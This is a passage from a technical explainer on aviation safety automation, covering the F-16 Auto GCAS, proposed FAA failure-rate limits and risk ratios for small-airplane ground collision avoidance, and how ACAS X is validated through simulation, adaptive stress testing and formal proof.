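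Bansal and colleagues allow the monitor to use a learned output only if that output is independent of the function the monitor is checking. A monitor that checks obstacle detection can use lane detection, because neither depends on the other. It cannot use an output that obstacle detection relies on, because a single error could then mislead both the driving program and the monitor.

This preserves the original guarantee as long as nothing other than obstacle detection fails. If lane detection also fails, the monitor may dismiss an obstacle directly ahead. The researchers acknowledge that in that case the new design is riskier than the old one, and they exclude such cases from both designs' guarantees.

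How much this matters depends on how often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Both use the same cameras and laser sensor, so glare or dirt could affect both even though neither depends on the other's output. The study assumes that no sensor fails, that lane detection is correct and that obstacles do not move.

Aircraft designers could borrow the rule about independent outputs more easily than the rest of the design. An airplane cannot stop as a last resort, as the car does, and other aircraft move. Requesting a new plan also takes time. In the dive, the airplane would lose another 45 meters of height during a request that took 0.3 seconds, so the monitor would have to make the request 0.3 seconds earlier.

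## How often may a last-second safety system fail or act by mistake?

No trigger setting prevents every crash without some needless interruptions, so engineers must decide how many interruptions, failed rescues and mistaken takeovers they can accept. Two versions of Auto GCAS provide evidence. The US Air Force has used one on F-16s since 2014, and a team working for the FAA has proposed numerical limits for another, for small private airplanes. Both follow fixed rules and use no machine learning.

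### How Auto GCAS decides to act

*Controlled flight into terrain* is an accident in which a pilot unintentionally flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. It causes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). US Air Force F-16s had 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012).

Program manager Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine that the Air Force had tried six warning systems on the F-16 before Auto GCAS, and the accident rate had not changed. The warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off, and no warning could help an unconscious pilot.

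Auto GCAS needs a digital terrain map, which the pilot loads before take-off. In flight, it finds the jet's position by satellite and inertial navigation and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead. It continually calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began at that moment. Just before the system acts, arrows converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. When the calculated path touches the profile, Auto GCAS rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the terrain is clear, then returns control to the pilot.

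Its design follows three tenets: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) applies the same tenets to small airplanes. Preventing collisions comes last because very few flights are ever about to hit the ground, while a harmful or annoying system affects every flight and protects nobody once pilots have switched it off.

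### Acting later than a pilot would

The developers had pilots fly toward the ground at many dive and bank angles to find out when an intervention would annoy them. Burns said the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team set Auto GCAS to act later than that, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of *available reaction time* left, which is the time before even an immediate recovery would fail.

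The 1.5 seconds can be compared with the trigger only if they, like the trigger, measure the time left to begin a recovery rather than the time to impact. A jet descending at 150 meters per second is 225 meters up when it is 1.5 seconds from impact, which is too low to recover if it needs 375 meters to level off.

If the pilot instead keeps 1.5 seconds in reserve, the jet starts to pull up at 600 meters. Auto GCAS would act between 495 and 413 meters. A pilot who is flying normally will therefore have started to pull up at least 0.7 seconds before the system would take over, and one who has not is probably in trouble. If the system triggered at two seconds, it would often take the controls from a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. Triggering at 0.1 seconds would leave only 15 meters to cover errors in the map, the jet's position and its predicted path.

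Test pilots plan dangerous dives in a similar way, using a *time safety margin*, the least reaction time that the planned maneuver leaves at any point. LeClair and colleagues report that Air Force test teams treat a margin above eight seconds as low risk, below four as medium and below 2.5 as high. Below 1.5 seconds, the teams require a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system. These thresholds are for trained crews who expect the danger, and nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities behind them. Based on limited flight tests, LeClair and colleagues consider four to ten seconds acceptable for an unaware, disoriented private pilot.

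The standard for terrain warnings in civil airplanes combines time with a fixed height, which helps explain why those warnings annoy pilots. In cruise, the warning must come early enough for a pilot who takes three seconds to respond to clear the ground by 200 feet. Near an airport, the standard assumes one second and 100 feet. The equivalent time safety margin is

margin = required clearance / descent rate + assumed pilot delay.

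| Descent rate | Least margin in cruise | Least margin near an airport |
|---|---|---|
| 250 feet per minute | 51 s | 25 s |
| 500 feet per minute | 27 s | 13 s |
| 2,000 feet per minute | 9 s | 4 s |
| 4,000 feet per minute | 6 s | 2.5 s |

A system that had to take control 51 seconds ahead would interrupt many gentle, deliberate descents. In a fast descent near an airport, 2.5 seconds may be too little time for an autopilot that can only maneuver gently. LeClair and colleagues therefore keep the standard's heights as goals but let manufacturers choose how to meet them. In cruise, the system must not interfere with flight at 500 feet above the ground, and a recovery must clear the terrain by 200 feet. Near airports, the two heights are 250 and 100 feet.

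### The Arizona rescue and the number of saves

The unconscious student's dive over Arizona happened on May 5, 2016. In Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student recalls waking to his instructor saying "recover." He was confused for about a second, then saw the ground approaching and began to pull up, by which time Auto GCAS was already rolling the jet upright.

Accounts of the dive's length differ, partly because they cover different parts of it. Hobbs and colleagues' figure of less than ten seconds covers only the fall to below 8,000 feet. The aviation website Fighter Sweep gives about 15 seconds for a fall from 17,000 feet to the ground, and just under 30 seconds from the loss of control to full recovery. It also reports that the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

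At that speed, the jet covered 1,100 feet during the student's one second of confusion. As with any save, whether he would have survived without Auto GCAS is a matter of judgment. He was waking up and did pull, but the jet leveled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground, so he would probably have died if the recovery had started about three seconds later.

This was the fourth confirmed save, according to Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* updates the count to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

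None of these accounts mentions a failed rescue, but none gives the number of needless recoveries. AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Twelve saves in 12 attempts would be consistent with this claim but would not confirm it, because a system that worked only 80 percent of the time would have a 7 percent chance of the same result.

The accident history is somewhat better evidence. The 34 accidents from 1992 to 2004 average two to three a year. If Auto GCAS was preventing most such accidents, it should have saved a jet about that often, and the ten saves in its first six years come close. This comparison is rough because it does not correct for changes in the number of jets or the hours they flew. Kevin Price, a fighter expert at AFRL, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's newer F-16s.

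### Adapting the system to small airplanes

LeClair and colleagues wrote their roadmap for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. It describes how a manufacturer could get Auto GCAS approved for single-engine piston airplanes weighing up to 6,000 pounds. The team, which included people who had helped test the military system, openly argues for approval.

A small airplane cannot maneuver as hard as a fighter to escape a collision. Its autopilot usually commands less than 2 g, and the airplane may be unable to climb over a ridge ahead. If the system could only climb, it would have to act early. A system that can also turn left or right can wait until its last remaining escape is about to become impossible, which reduces nuisance activations.

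The end of the recovery needs as much care as the start. Auto GCAS on the F-16 hands control straight back to a pilot who wants to continue the mission. A private pilot may still be disoriented, so LeClair and colleagues recommend that, once the airplane is clear of the terrain, the autopilot keep climbing on its current heading. They advise against leveling off, because the airplane could then fly into the same mountain.

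NASA's ground-avoidance software flew with a commercial autopilot on 53 test flights totaling 61 hours. The system avoided terrain in re-created accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

A larger study of NASA's software confirmed that it prevents collisions but found far more nuisance activations. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 60,000 conditions, and the software protected the airplane in 98.5 percent of them. The study also applied the software to the recorded paths of more than 8,000 real flights, totaling over 3,000 hours. The software would have taken over unnecessarily on more than 30 percent of those flights, especially near airports.

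That is about 2,400 flights. Even if each had only one activation, the rate would be 0.8 per hour. LeClair and colleagues would allow a nuisance rate of at most 0.1 per hour anywhere. The real rate may be lower, because at least one activation came from an error in the recorded height. But others came from touch-and-go landings and practice emergency landings, which private pilots do fly. Hook and colleagues conclude that this version needs more tuning.

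The 61 hours of test flights do not contradict this. They are too few to measure a low nuisance rate. A system that averages one nuisance activation every 100 hours would have a better than even chance of producing none in 61.

### The proposed limits

LeClair and colleagues place each kind of failure in one of the FAA's severity classes and propose a limit on how often it may occur. They adapt these limits from the FAA's rules for TCAS.

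| Case | What happens | Severity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | The system works as designed but takes over needlessly or too early | Minor | 10⁻³ per flight hour in cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain; up to 10⁻¹ in continuous flight at the lowest normal heights there |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision | A fault or wrong data makes the system take over and endangers a safe flight | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ per flight hour near airports; 10⁻⁵ in cruise |
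| Unresolved collision | The danger is real, but the recovery fails | Catastrophic | 10⁻³ per flight hour |

An erroneous activation that creates no risk of collision, such as a needless climb high above flat land, counts as only a major failure. The ordinary limit for such airplanes then applies, which is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.

The limits for erroneous activations do not cover every combination of altitude and distance from an airport. "Near airports" means within three nautical miles of one and below 1,000 feet, while "cruise" means more than five nautical miles away and above 1,000 feet. An airplane flying up a valley at 600 feet, ten miles from the nearest airport, fits neither definition, although a wrong turn there could easily be fatal. A manufacturer would have to agree with the FAA on which limit applies.

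The limit of one unresolved collision per 1,000 hours is hard to interpret. It cannot sensibly describe how often airplanes may crash, because it is about 100 times the rate of fatal accidents in United States general aviation. That rate was 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, from all causes.

The figure comes from a TCAS rule that limits how often the equipment may fail to do its job. Elsewhere, LeClair and colleagues compare it with a pilot's chance of crashing once the danger has arisen. It makes most sense as a limit of one failure per 1,000 attempted rescues. Hook and colleagues found 98.5 percent protection, or 15 failures in 1,000. That would be far too many failures under this limit, although the conditions they simulated may not occur equally often in real flying.

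The roadmap proposes design assurance level C for the software. Software whose failure would be hazardous needs level B on a large airliner, but level C is enough under the FAA's guidance for small single-engine airplanes.

The terrain map needs to be assured under a separate standard for aeronautical data. Nearly all the major or hazardous deficiencies that engineers first found in the military system came from wrong, corrupted or missing terrain data. A false peak in the map could trigger a sudden climb over a flat field, and a hill missing from the map could lie in the path of the recovery.

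### Calculating the risk ratio

Meeting the separate limits does not prove that the system makes flying safer overall. For that, LeClair and colleagues use the *risk ratio*, the collision risk with the system divided by the collision risk without it. One sentence in their report has the fraction upside down, but their equation is correct:

risk ratio = (not preventable + unresolved + induced) / collisions without the system.

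A collision is *not preventable* if avoiding it is outside the system's capabilities, for example because the system does not act when the landing gear is down. In an *unresolved* collision, the system tries to avoid the terrain but fails. An *induced* collision happens on a flight that was safe until the system acted. The system reduces collisions overall if the ratio is below 1 and increases them if it is above 1.

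In this invented case, airplanes without the system have ten collisions in every million flight hours.

| With the system | Collisions per million flight hours |
|---|---|
| Not preventable | 2 |
| Unresolved | 1 |
| Induced | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **3.5** |

The ratio is 3.5 / 10 = 0.35, so the system prevents nearly two thirds of the collisions, even though it fails in one of every eight preventable cases. If it failed in only one of every 1,000, the ratio would be 0.25.

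The number of induced collisions depends on how often an erroneous activation ends in a collision. At the cruise limit of 10⁻⁵ erroneous activations per flight hour, there would be ten in a million hours. If all ten ended in a collision, the ratio would be (2 + 1 + 10) / 10 = 1.3, and the system would make flying more dangerous. If only 1 percent did, induced collisions would fall to 0.1 and the ratio to 0.31.

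The ratio reaches 1 if seven of the erroneous activations, or 70 percent, cause a collision. The looser limit for airports allows 100 erroneous activations in a million hours, so 7 percent would be enough to reach 1 if the other figures stayed the same. Nobody has measured the real percentage, but it could well exceed 1 percent because the proposed limits apply only to activations that have already created a risk of collision.

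### Why the roadmap accepts more risk than usual

The roadmap's proposed limits are generally looser than the FAA's ordinary ones. For hazardous failures in small single-engine airplanes, its limit in cruise matches the ordinary limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, but its limit near airports is ten times higher. The difference is greatest for failed rescues, which the roadmap classifies as catastrophic. It proposes a limit of 10⁻³ for these, compared with the ordinary 10⁻⁶.

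The argument for accepting failed rescues is strong. The ordinary limits assume a flight is going normally until a failure puts it in danger. But when Auto GCAS acts correctly, the airplane is already about to hit the ground. A failed recovery usually ends in the crash that would have happened anyway, so even an imperfect system saves lives.

LeClair and colleagues still want a minimum level of performance. They propose that, once the system takes over, it should fail less often than an average pilot would crash from that point. If one pilot in 1,000 would crash, the system must fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. This prevents the system from taking over from pilots who would have done better. But the standard gets looser the later the system acts. If half of all pilots would crash from that point, a system that failed in 40 percent of its rescues would pass.

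For erroneous activations, the roadmap uses TCAS as a precedent. The FAA treats an incorrect TCAS advisory on an airliner as hazardous, which would normally mean a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. But it allows false advisories at rates of 10⁻⁴ near airports and 10⁻⁵ en route, because TCAS prevents more collisions than it causes.

The precedent is weaker for Auto GCAS. A false TCAS advisory can usually cause a collision only if another aircraft is nearby, and a pilot has to fly the maneuver. Auto GCAS flies the maneuver itself, and near an airport the ground is always close. LeClair and colleagues suggest that the system should strongly suppress activations during take-off and landing. This would reduce mistakes where they are most dangerous, but the system would also fail to respond to some real dangers. In the invented case, each additional unprevented collision per million hours raises the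 ratio by 0.1.

The roadmap also limits how abruptly a mistake can move the airplane. Auto GCAS sends its commands through an independent autopilot, which moves the controls only at its normal rates. A fault in Auto GCAS can therefore turn the airplane the wrong way but cannot suddenly move the controls to their stops. This gives the pilot more time to disconnect it.

An alert pilot could use that time well on a clear day, when the pilot can see that there is no mountain ahead. In cloud, the pilot would have to compare instruments while the airplane climbed or turned unexpectedly. Pilots who are distracted, disoriented or unconscious, whom Auto GCAS is meant to save, may not respond at all. Most erroneous activations would happen to alert pilots, since the fault does not depend on the pilot's condition. But a sudden maneuver in cloud can disorient a pilot, so manufacturers cannot treat erroneous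 activation and pilot disorientation as entirely independent.

### Harm to a flight that was safe

Preventing more collisions than it causes does not by itself justify a system that kills people who were in no danger. In the hypothetical case, the system prevents seven collisions per million hours and causes 0.5, but the people killed in the collisions it causes would have landed safely without it.

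The benefit is also unequal. The system in the example leaves each pilot with 30 percent of the original collision risk and adds 0.5 collisions per million hours. If a pilot's own risk is *r* collisions per million hours, the risk with the system is

0.3r + 0.5.

A pilot who often flies through mountains in poor weather might have a risk of 30, which the system would reduce to 9.5. A careful pilot who flies over plains in good weather might have a risk of 0.2, which the system would raise to 0.56. Any pilot whose own risk is below about 0.7 would be safer without the system, although the fleet as a whole is much safer with it. Over flat land, the risk the system adds would probably be smaller than 0.5, because there is less to hit.

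One could reply that pilots do not know which group they belong to. Many pilots who fly into terrain presumably considered themselves careful, and a system that only the reckless installed would save few people. This supports fitting the system widely, but it does not establish how much induced harm a manufacturer may accept. Passengers cannot judge the pilot or switch the system off, so they have an even stronger claim not to be put in new danger.

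LeClair and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say failures that add danger should be rarer than failed rescues and call them "a completely different situation philosophically". Citing the 737 MAX, they add that showing how many collisions a system prevents is not enough. But their limits apply to erroneous activations, while the objection is about the collisions that result from those activations.

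A separate limit on induced collisions would answer it more directly. An obvious candidate is the FAA's ordinary limit for a catastrophic failure in this class of airplane, one in a million flight hours. If a system produced as many erroneous activations as the roadmap allows, no more than one in ten could then end in a collision in cruise, and no more than one in 100 near airports. The manufacturer would have to show that pilots can stop the rest in time, including in cloud.

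## How can events that are rare and last only seconds be tested?

Limits such as one failed rescue in 1,000 are useful only if a manufacturer can show that its system meets them. The most direct way is to test the system many times and count the failures, but this soon becomes impossible for rare events.

### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. An engineer who sees no failure in 3/*p* trials can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below *p*.

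Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 encounters requires 3,000 encounters without a failure. For a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion flight hours, the requirement is three billion hours without a failure. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the test would take 40 years even if every airliner carried the system. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, where *p* is the claimed maximum failure rate.

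The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same throughout and, above all, that the trials resemble real use. Flying one encounter 3,000 times with the same software gives little more information than flying it once. If engineers correct the software after 2,900 trials, strictly speaking, they have to start the count again. 3,000 successes over flat land in clear weather are weak evidence that the system will work over mountains in cloud.

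Measuring failures per dangerous encounter instead of per flight hour greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose an airplane has one dangerous encounter every 100,000 hours, and its collision avoidance system fails in one of every 1,000 such encounters. The system then fails once every 100 million hours. Confirming that rate would take 300 million hours of normal flying, but only 3,000 dangerous encounters. Flying 3,000 real near collisions would be too dangerous, so engineers simulate them. They used such simulations extensively to develop ACAS X, the successor to TCAS.

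### How ACAS X chooses its advice

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft along straight lines, then picks the direction (up or down) that separates them more and the weakest advisory in that direction that separates them enough. Changing one rule can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

ACAS X instead uses a table that lists, for each situation, the expected penalty for every possible advisory, including none, and it selects the option with the lowest. A computer calculates the table in advance by treating the encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the action taken. In the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, five quantities describe the situation: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the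 time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. The probabilities account for random acceleration by the intruder and variation in the pilot's response time.

The cost *J* of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost in s′,

where *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, and the sum covers every possible *s′*. A collision costs a great deal. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory costs a little.

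Suppose, with invented numbers, that ACAS X assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 10 to an advisory. Telling the pilot to climb now leaves a 0.1 percent chance of a collision, so the expected penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. If ACAS X waits a second, the intruder may level off, and then no advisory is needed. If the intruder keeps coming, a climb advisory issued then leaves a 2 percent chance of a collision, and the expected penalty is 10 + 20 = 30. When the intruder has a 20 percent chance of continuing, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than 11, so ACAS X waits. When the chance is 50 percent, the expected penalty for waiting is 15, so ACAS X tells the pilot to climb. Calculating the expected penalties at one moment requires those for one second later, so the computer starts from the moment of closest approach and works backward, a method called *dynamic programming*.

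In flight, ACAS X cannot determine the situation exactly. Its tracking software supplies several possible situations with a probability for each, and ACAS X averages the costs, weighted by these probabilities. If the 20 percent case has a probability of 0.7 and the 50 percent case 0.3, the average cost of waiting is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.7, which is lower than the cost of an advisory. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, the average cost of waiting is 11.4, and ACAS X issues the advisory.

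Some of the resulting advice looks wrong. ACAS X may issue no alert just before a collision because it is too late for any maneuver to help. It may also delay an alert when an intruder is at almost the same height, because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up higher. A tester therefore cannot judge the table by whether individual entries look sensible.

Engineers choose the costs and probabilities for ACAS X, a computer calculates the table from them, and the table stays fixed in flight. Katz and colleagues trace this approach to modern machine learning, but the table is not trained on examples, so ACAS X does not fall neatly into either of the usual categories.

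### Millions of simulated encounters

A simulation is useful only if its encounters resemble real ones. Engineers generate the simulated encounters from an *encounter model*, which describes statistically how aircraft behave when they are close together. For ACAS X, the modelers took nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters and fitted two linked sets of probabilities. One generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other changes them step by step. The model preserves relationships between quantities, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at greater heights. Separate models cover encounters under air traffic control, where a controller may direct both aircraft, and encounters where pilots avoid each other by sight.

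The simulator then runs each encounter with and without the system and counts *near midair collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Comparing the counts with and without the system gives its risk ratio.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce some of the FAA's results for TCAS and a late development version of ACAS Xa:

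| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision probability, radar-based model | 5,956,128 | 2.2 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| Near-collision probability, largest set | 75,173,906 | 4.4 in 10,000 | 3.6 in 10,000 |
| Near-collision probability, most dangerous set | 100,000 | 4.1 in 100 | 1.9 in 100 |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Reversed advisories | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 |

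If every encounter in the radar-based set counts equally, TCAS had about 1,300 near collisions and ACAS Xa had about 1,040. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. ACAS Xa also issued half as many alerts, so the gain in safety did not come from alerting more often.

These results also allow an estimate of the collision rate per flight hour. Suppose an airliner has one such encounter every 10,000 hours, and one near collision in ten is a real collision. The collision rate with ACAS Xa is then 10⁻⁴ × 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Six million simulated encounters thus help estimate a rate that would take billions of flight hours to measure directly. But if encounters are ten times as common as assumed, the collision rate is also ten times as high, and simulating more encounters would not reveal the error.

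The rarest failures are hard to test even in simulation. If the probability of a near collision is 10⁻⁹ per encounter, engineers would have to simulate billions of encounters to observe even a few. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by making dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterward. If the simulator generates a certain sharp turn 100 times as often as it occurs in reality, each near collision that follows from it counts as one hundredth of a near collision. This works well only if the engineers already have some idea which encounters are dangerous.

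### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the dangerous encounters automatically. The search algorithm controls the simulator's random events, such as a turn by the intruder, and tries to maximize a reward:

reward = bonus for a near collision − miss distance if there is none + Σ log(probability of each event).

The last term favors likely failures. Almost any system will fail if another aircraft chases it, but engineers learn more from a failure that needs only a slightly unusual turn. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, to improve its choices from one attempt to the next. This learning happens only in the test tool, not in ACAS X, which the search treats as a black box.

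Lee and colleagues, members of the ACAS X validation team, searched from 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found near collisions in 18. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one case, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot was then below the other aircraft and started climbing toward it.

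With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 situations. Some happened because of the way the aircraft coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs, each telling another not to climb or not to descend. If one aircraft receives both messages, it stays level while the others go around it. In the cases the search found, all three aircraft received both messages, and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

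The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not, although ACAS X had been safer on average in the large simulations. They kept 27,000 simulated flights from 2,700 starting situations, 28 of which ended in such a failure. The reverse search found 39 flights in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids needless alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

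The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 situations, but this is not a failure rate, because the search was designed to cause them and most needed very unlikely combinations of events. The other 82 situations may also be unsafe, since the search could have missed a failure. In addition, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay.

### Proving that advice is safe

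A mathematical proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions. For each advisory that ACAS X can give, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) works out a region of positions and speeds and proves that a pilot who follows the advisory from there will avoid a near collision. The proof is limited to these regions because two aircraft may already be too close for any advisory to prevent a collision.

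Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot flies level for three seconds and then pulls up at a quarter g, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 8.6 seconds. The proof also has to cover pilots who accelerate downward at up to a third of a g during the delay. In the worst case, gaining 100 feet then takes about 17 seconds, so the advisory is in the safe region only if the intruder is at least that many seconds away.

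The researchers verified the regions with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. They then compared the regions with all 648,591,384,375 points in a development version of the table. With a three-second pilot delay, either the table's advice was safe or no safe advice was available at 97.7 percent of the points. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

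In one of these cases, an airplane is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute toward an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending equally fast. If neither changed course, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice was not to climb. A pilot who obeyed at once would level off and pass within 67 feet of the intruder. The cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, which the developers began improving. Their simulations had independently revealed similar behavior, but the proof added a complete list of the suspect points, which the team could turn into new tests.

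The 2.3 percent is not a failure rate either, because some points are more common in flight than others and ACAS X can often correct its first advisory a few seconds later. This proof did not allow for such corrections. A later version of the proof did, and the number of suspect points fell to hundreds of millions. The result may also be too optimistic, because the proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The proof covers the points of the table but not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, and it leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

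In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may maneuver at any moment, even in the worst possible way, and prove that the other pilot still has a response that avoids a collision. They must still limit how hard the intruder can maneuver, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

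The original proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to generate the formula for a safe region automatically. Engineers can reuse the safe regions when the table changes because the regions do not depend on it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the ACAS X proof from one form of the safety formula to another without starting again.

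### What flight tests add

The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns. These flights could not measure how often near collisions occur, because the aircraft had to keep a safe distance throughout. Even 279 random encounters would produce only 0.06 near collisions on average, at the simulated rate of about two in 10,000. The team used the flights to collect data for checking its simulators, gather pilots' opinions of the alerts and identify several performance problems to fix.

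Airline pilots then flew with the system in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months. Katz and colleagues report that this evaluation led to changes to the traffic advisory logic and the tracking software. Such flights are good at exposing frequent problems. A nuisance alert that occurs once in 100 hours has a 95 percent chance of appearing within 300 hours.

Something that annoys pilots in such a trial can also affect safety. The trial of TCAS before its general introduction led designers to raise the height below which the system limits its alerts. Because of a limit of this kind, the jet over the Potomac later received no resolution advisory.

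### ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft

Many drones climb more slowly than an airliner. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, therefore advises gentler climbs and descents than the airliner version, and it can also advise turns. It chooses turns from a separate table, based on the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the relative heading of the two aircraft, their speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they are too close vertically.

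Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs and descents. If one aircraft climbs, the other should descend. But two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example both to the right, and when one overtakes the other, they should turn opposite ways. When their paths cross, the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu therefore looks up its coordination message in another optimized table, which testers also have to check.

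They also need different encounters. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) uses a set of encounters in which the protected aircraft hovers while others loiter, land or take off around it. Modelers have to rely on expert judgment instead of radar data for aircraft types with little flying history. Drones must normally also keep well clear of other traffic, which means staying farther away than collision avoidance requires. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters designed to test one of these two tasks may not suit the other.

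The standards organization RTCA published a performance standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386, in December 2020, but a standard does not approve equipment for use. The FAA equipment approvals that Katz and colleagues list cover TCAS and ACAS Xa but not ACAS Xu, and their survey gives no example of ACAS Xu in routine service. Much of the research on ACAS Xu concerns neural networks that imitate its large tables. These networks are learned functions, so they need different evidence from the tables.

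### What simulation cannot settle

A simulator can produce only the kinds of encounter that its model includes. Suppose the model lacks a kind that makes up one in 10,000 real encounters, and the system fails to prevent a near collision in half of them. These failures would add 0.5 near collisions per 10,000 encounters to the 1.7 that the radar-based simulation gave for ACAS Xa, an increase of almost 30 percent. Simulating another billion encounters from the same model would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct for the missing kind. Stress testing has the same limitation, since its algorithm can combine the model's events in new ways but cannot add events that the model lacks.

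Averaging sensor measurements removes less error when the errors are correlated. If a height measurement has a random error of 100 feet each second, averaging 25 measurements reduces the error to about 20 feet. If the same fault makes every measurement 100 feet too high, the average is too high by the same amount. A simulator that draws a new error each second will therefore make the tracking software look better than it is if real errors persist. Katz and colleagues note that errors in the measured direction of an intruder persist. Engineers can simulate a persistent error they know about, but they need measurements from real flights to find out how long it lasts and which sensors share it.

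Pilots are also hard to model. Earlier simulations estimated that TCAS reduces the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and both pilots follow its advice, but by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft has it. Real crews often respond late or not at all, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on an assumption about how pilots respond, which the simulator cannot check.

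Traffic also changes. The designers of TCAS made assumptions about aircraft and traffic density that were reasonable in the 1990s, but needless alerts became more common as traffic increased. MIT Lincoln Laboratory published its model of controlled traffic in 2008, and *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) lists a second version from 2018. Delivery drones and air taxis could change low-altitude traffic much faster than that.

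Engineers can vary the assumptions they trust least. They can double the pilot's delay, make the sensor errors last longer or add drones, and see whether the system remains acceptable. This shows which assumptions matter most but not which values are right. Independent groups can also test the system with their own models, as they often do while a collision avoidance standard is being written.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods share assumptions, because one wrong assumption can make all their results wrong. For example, the large simulations and the two-aircraft stress tests both used the Lincoln Laboratory model, and the stress tests and the proof both assumed perfect sensors.

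A manufacturer whose encounter model includes only aircraft with transponders, which report their position or height by radio, can also limit its request for approval to airspace where every aircraft must carry one. The simulations then cover more of the traffic the system will meet. However, the approval doesn't count any ability to avoid gliders without transponders, and such a glider may still stray into that airspace.

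## What changes when the decision is learned from data?

A manufacturer can exclude gliders without transponders from an approval because engineers can describe them in a few words. Exclusions are harder to define for a function that learned from examples, because nobody wrote its rules. Engineers chose the examples and the training procedure, and they have to find out afterward how the trained function behaves.

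The learned functions in the two main cases below are *neural networks*, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights.

### The evidence that training removes

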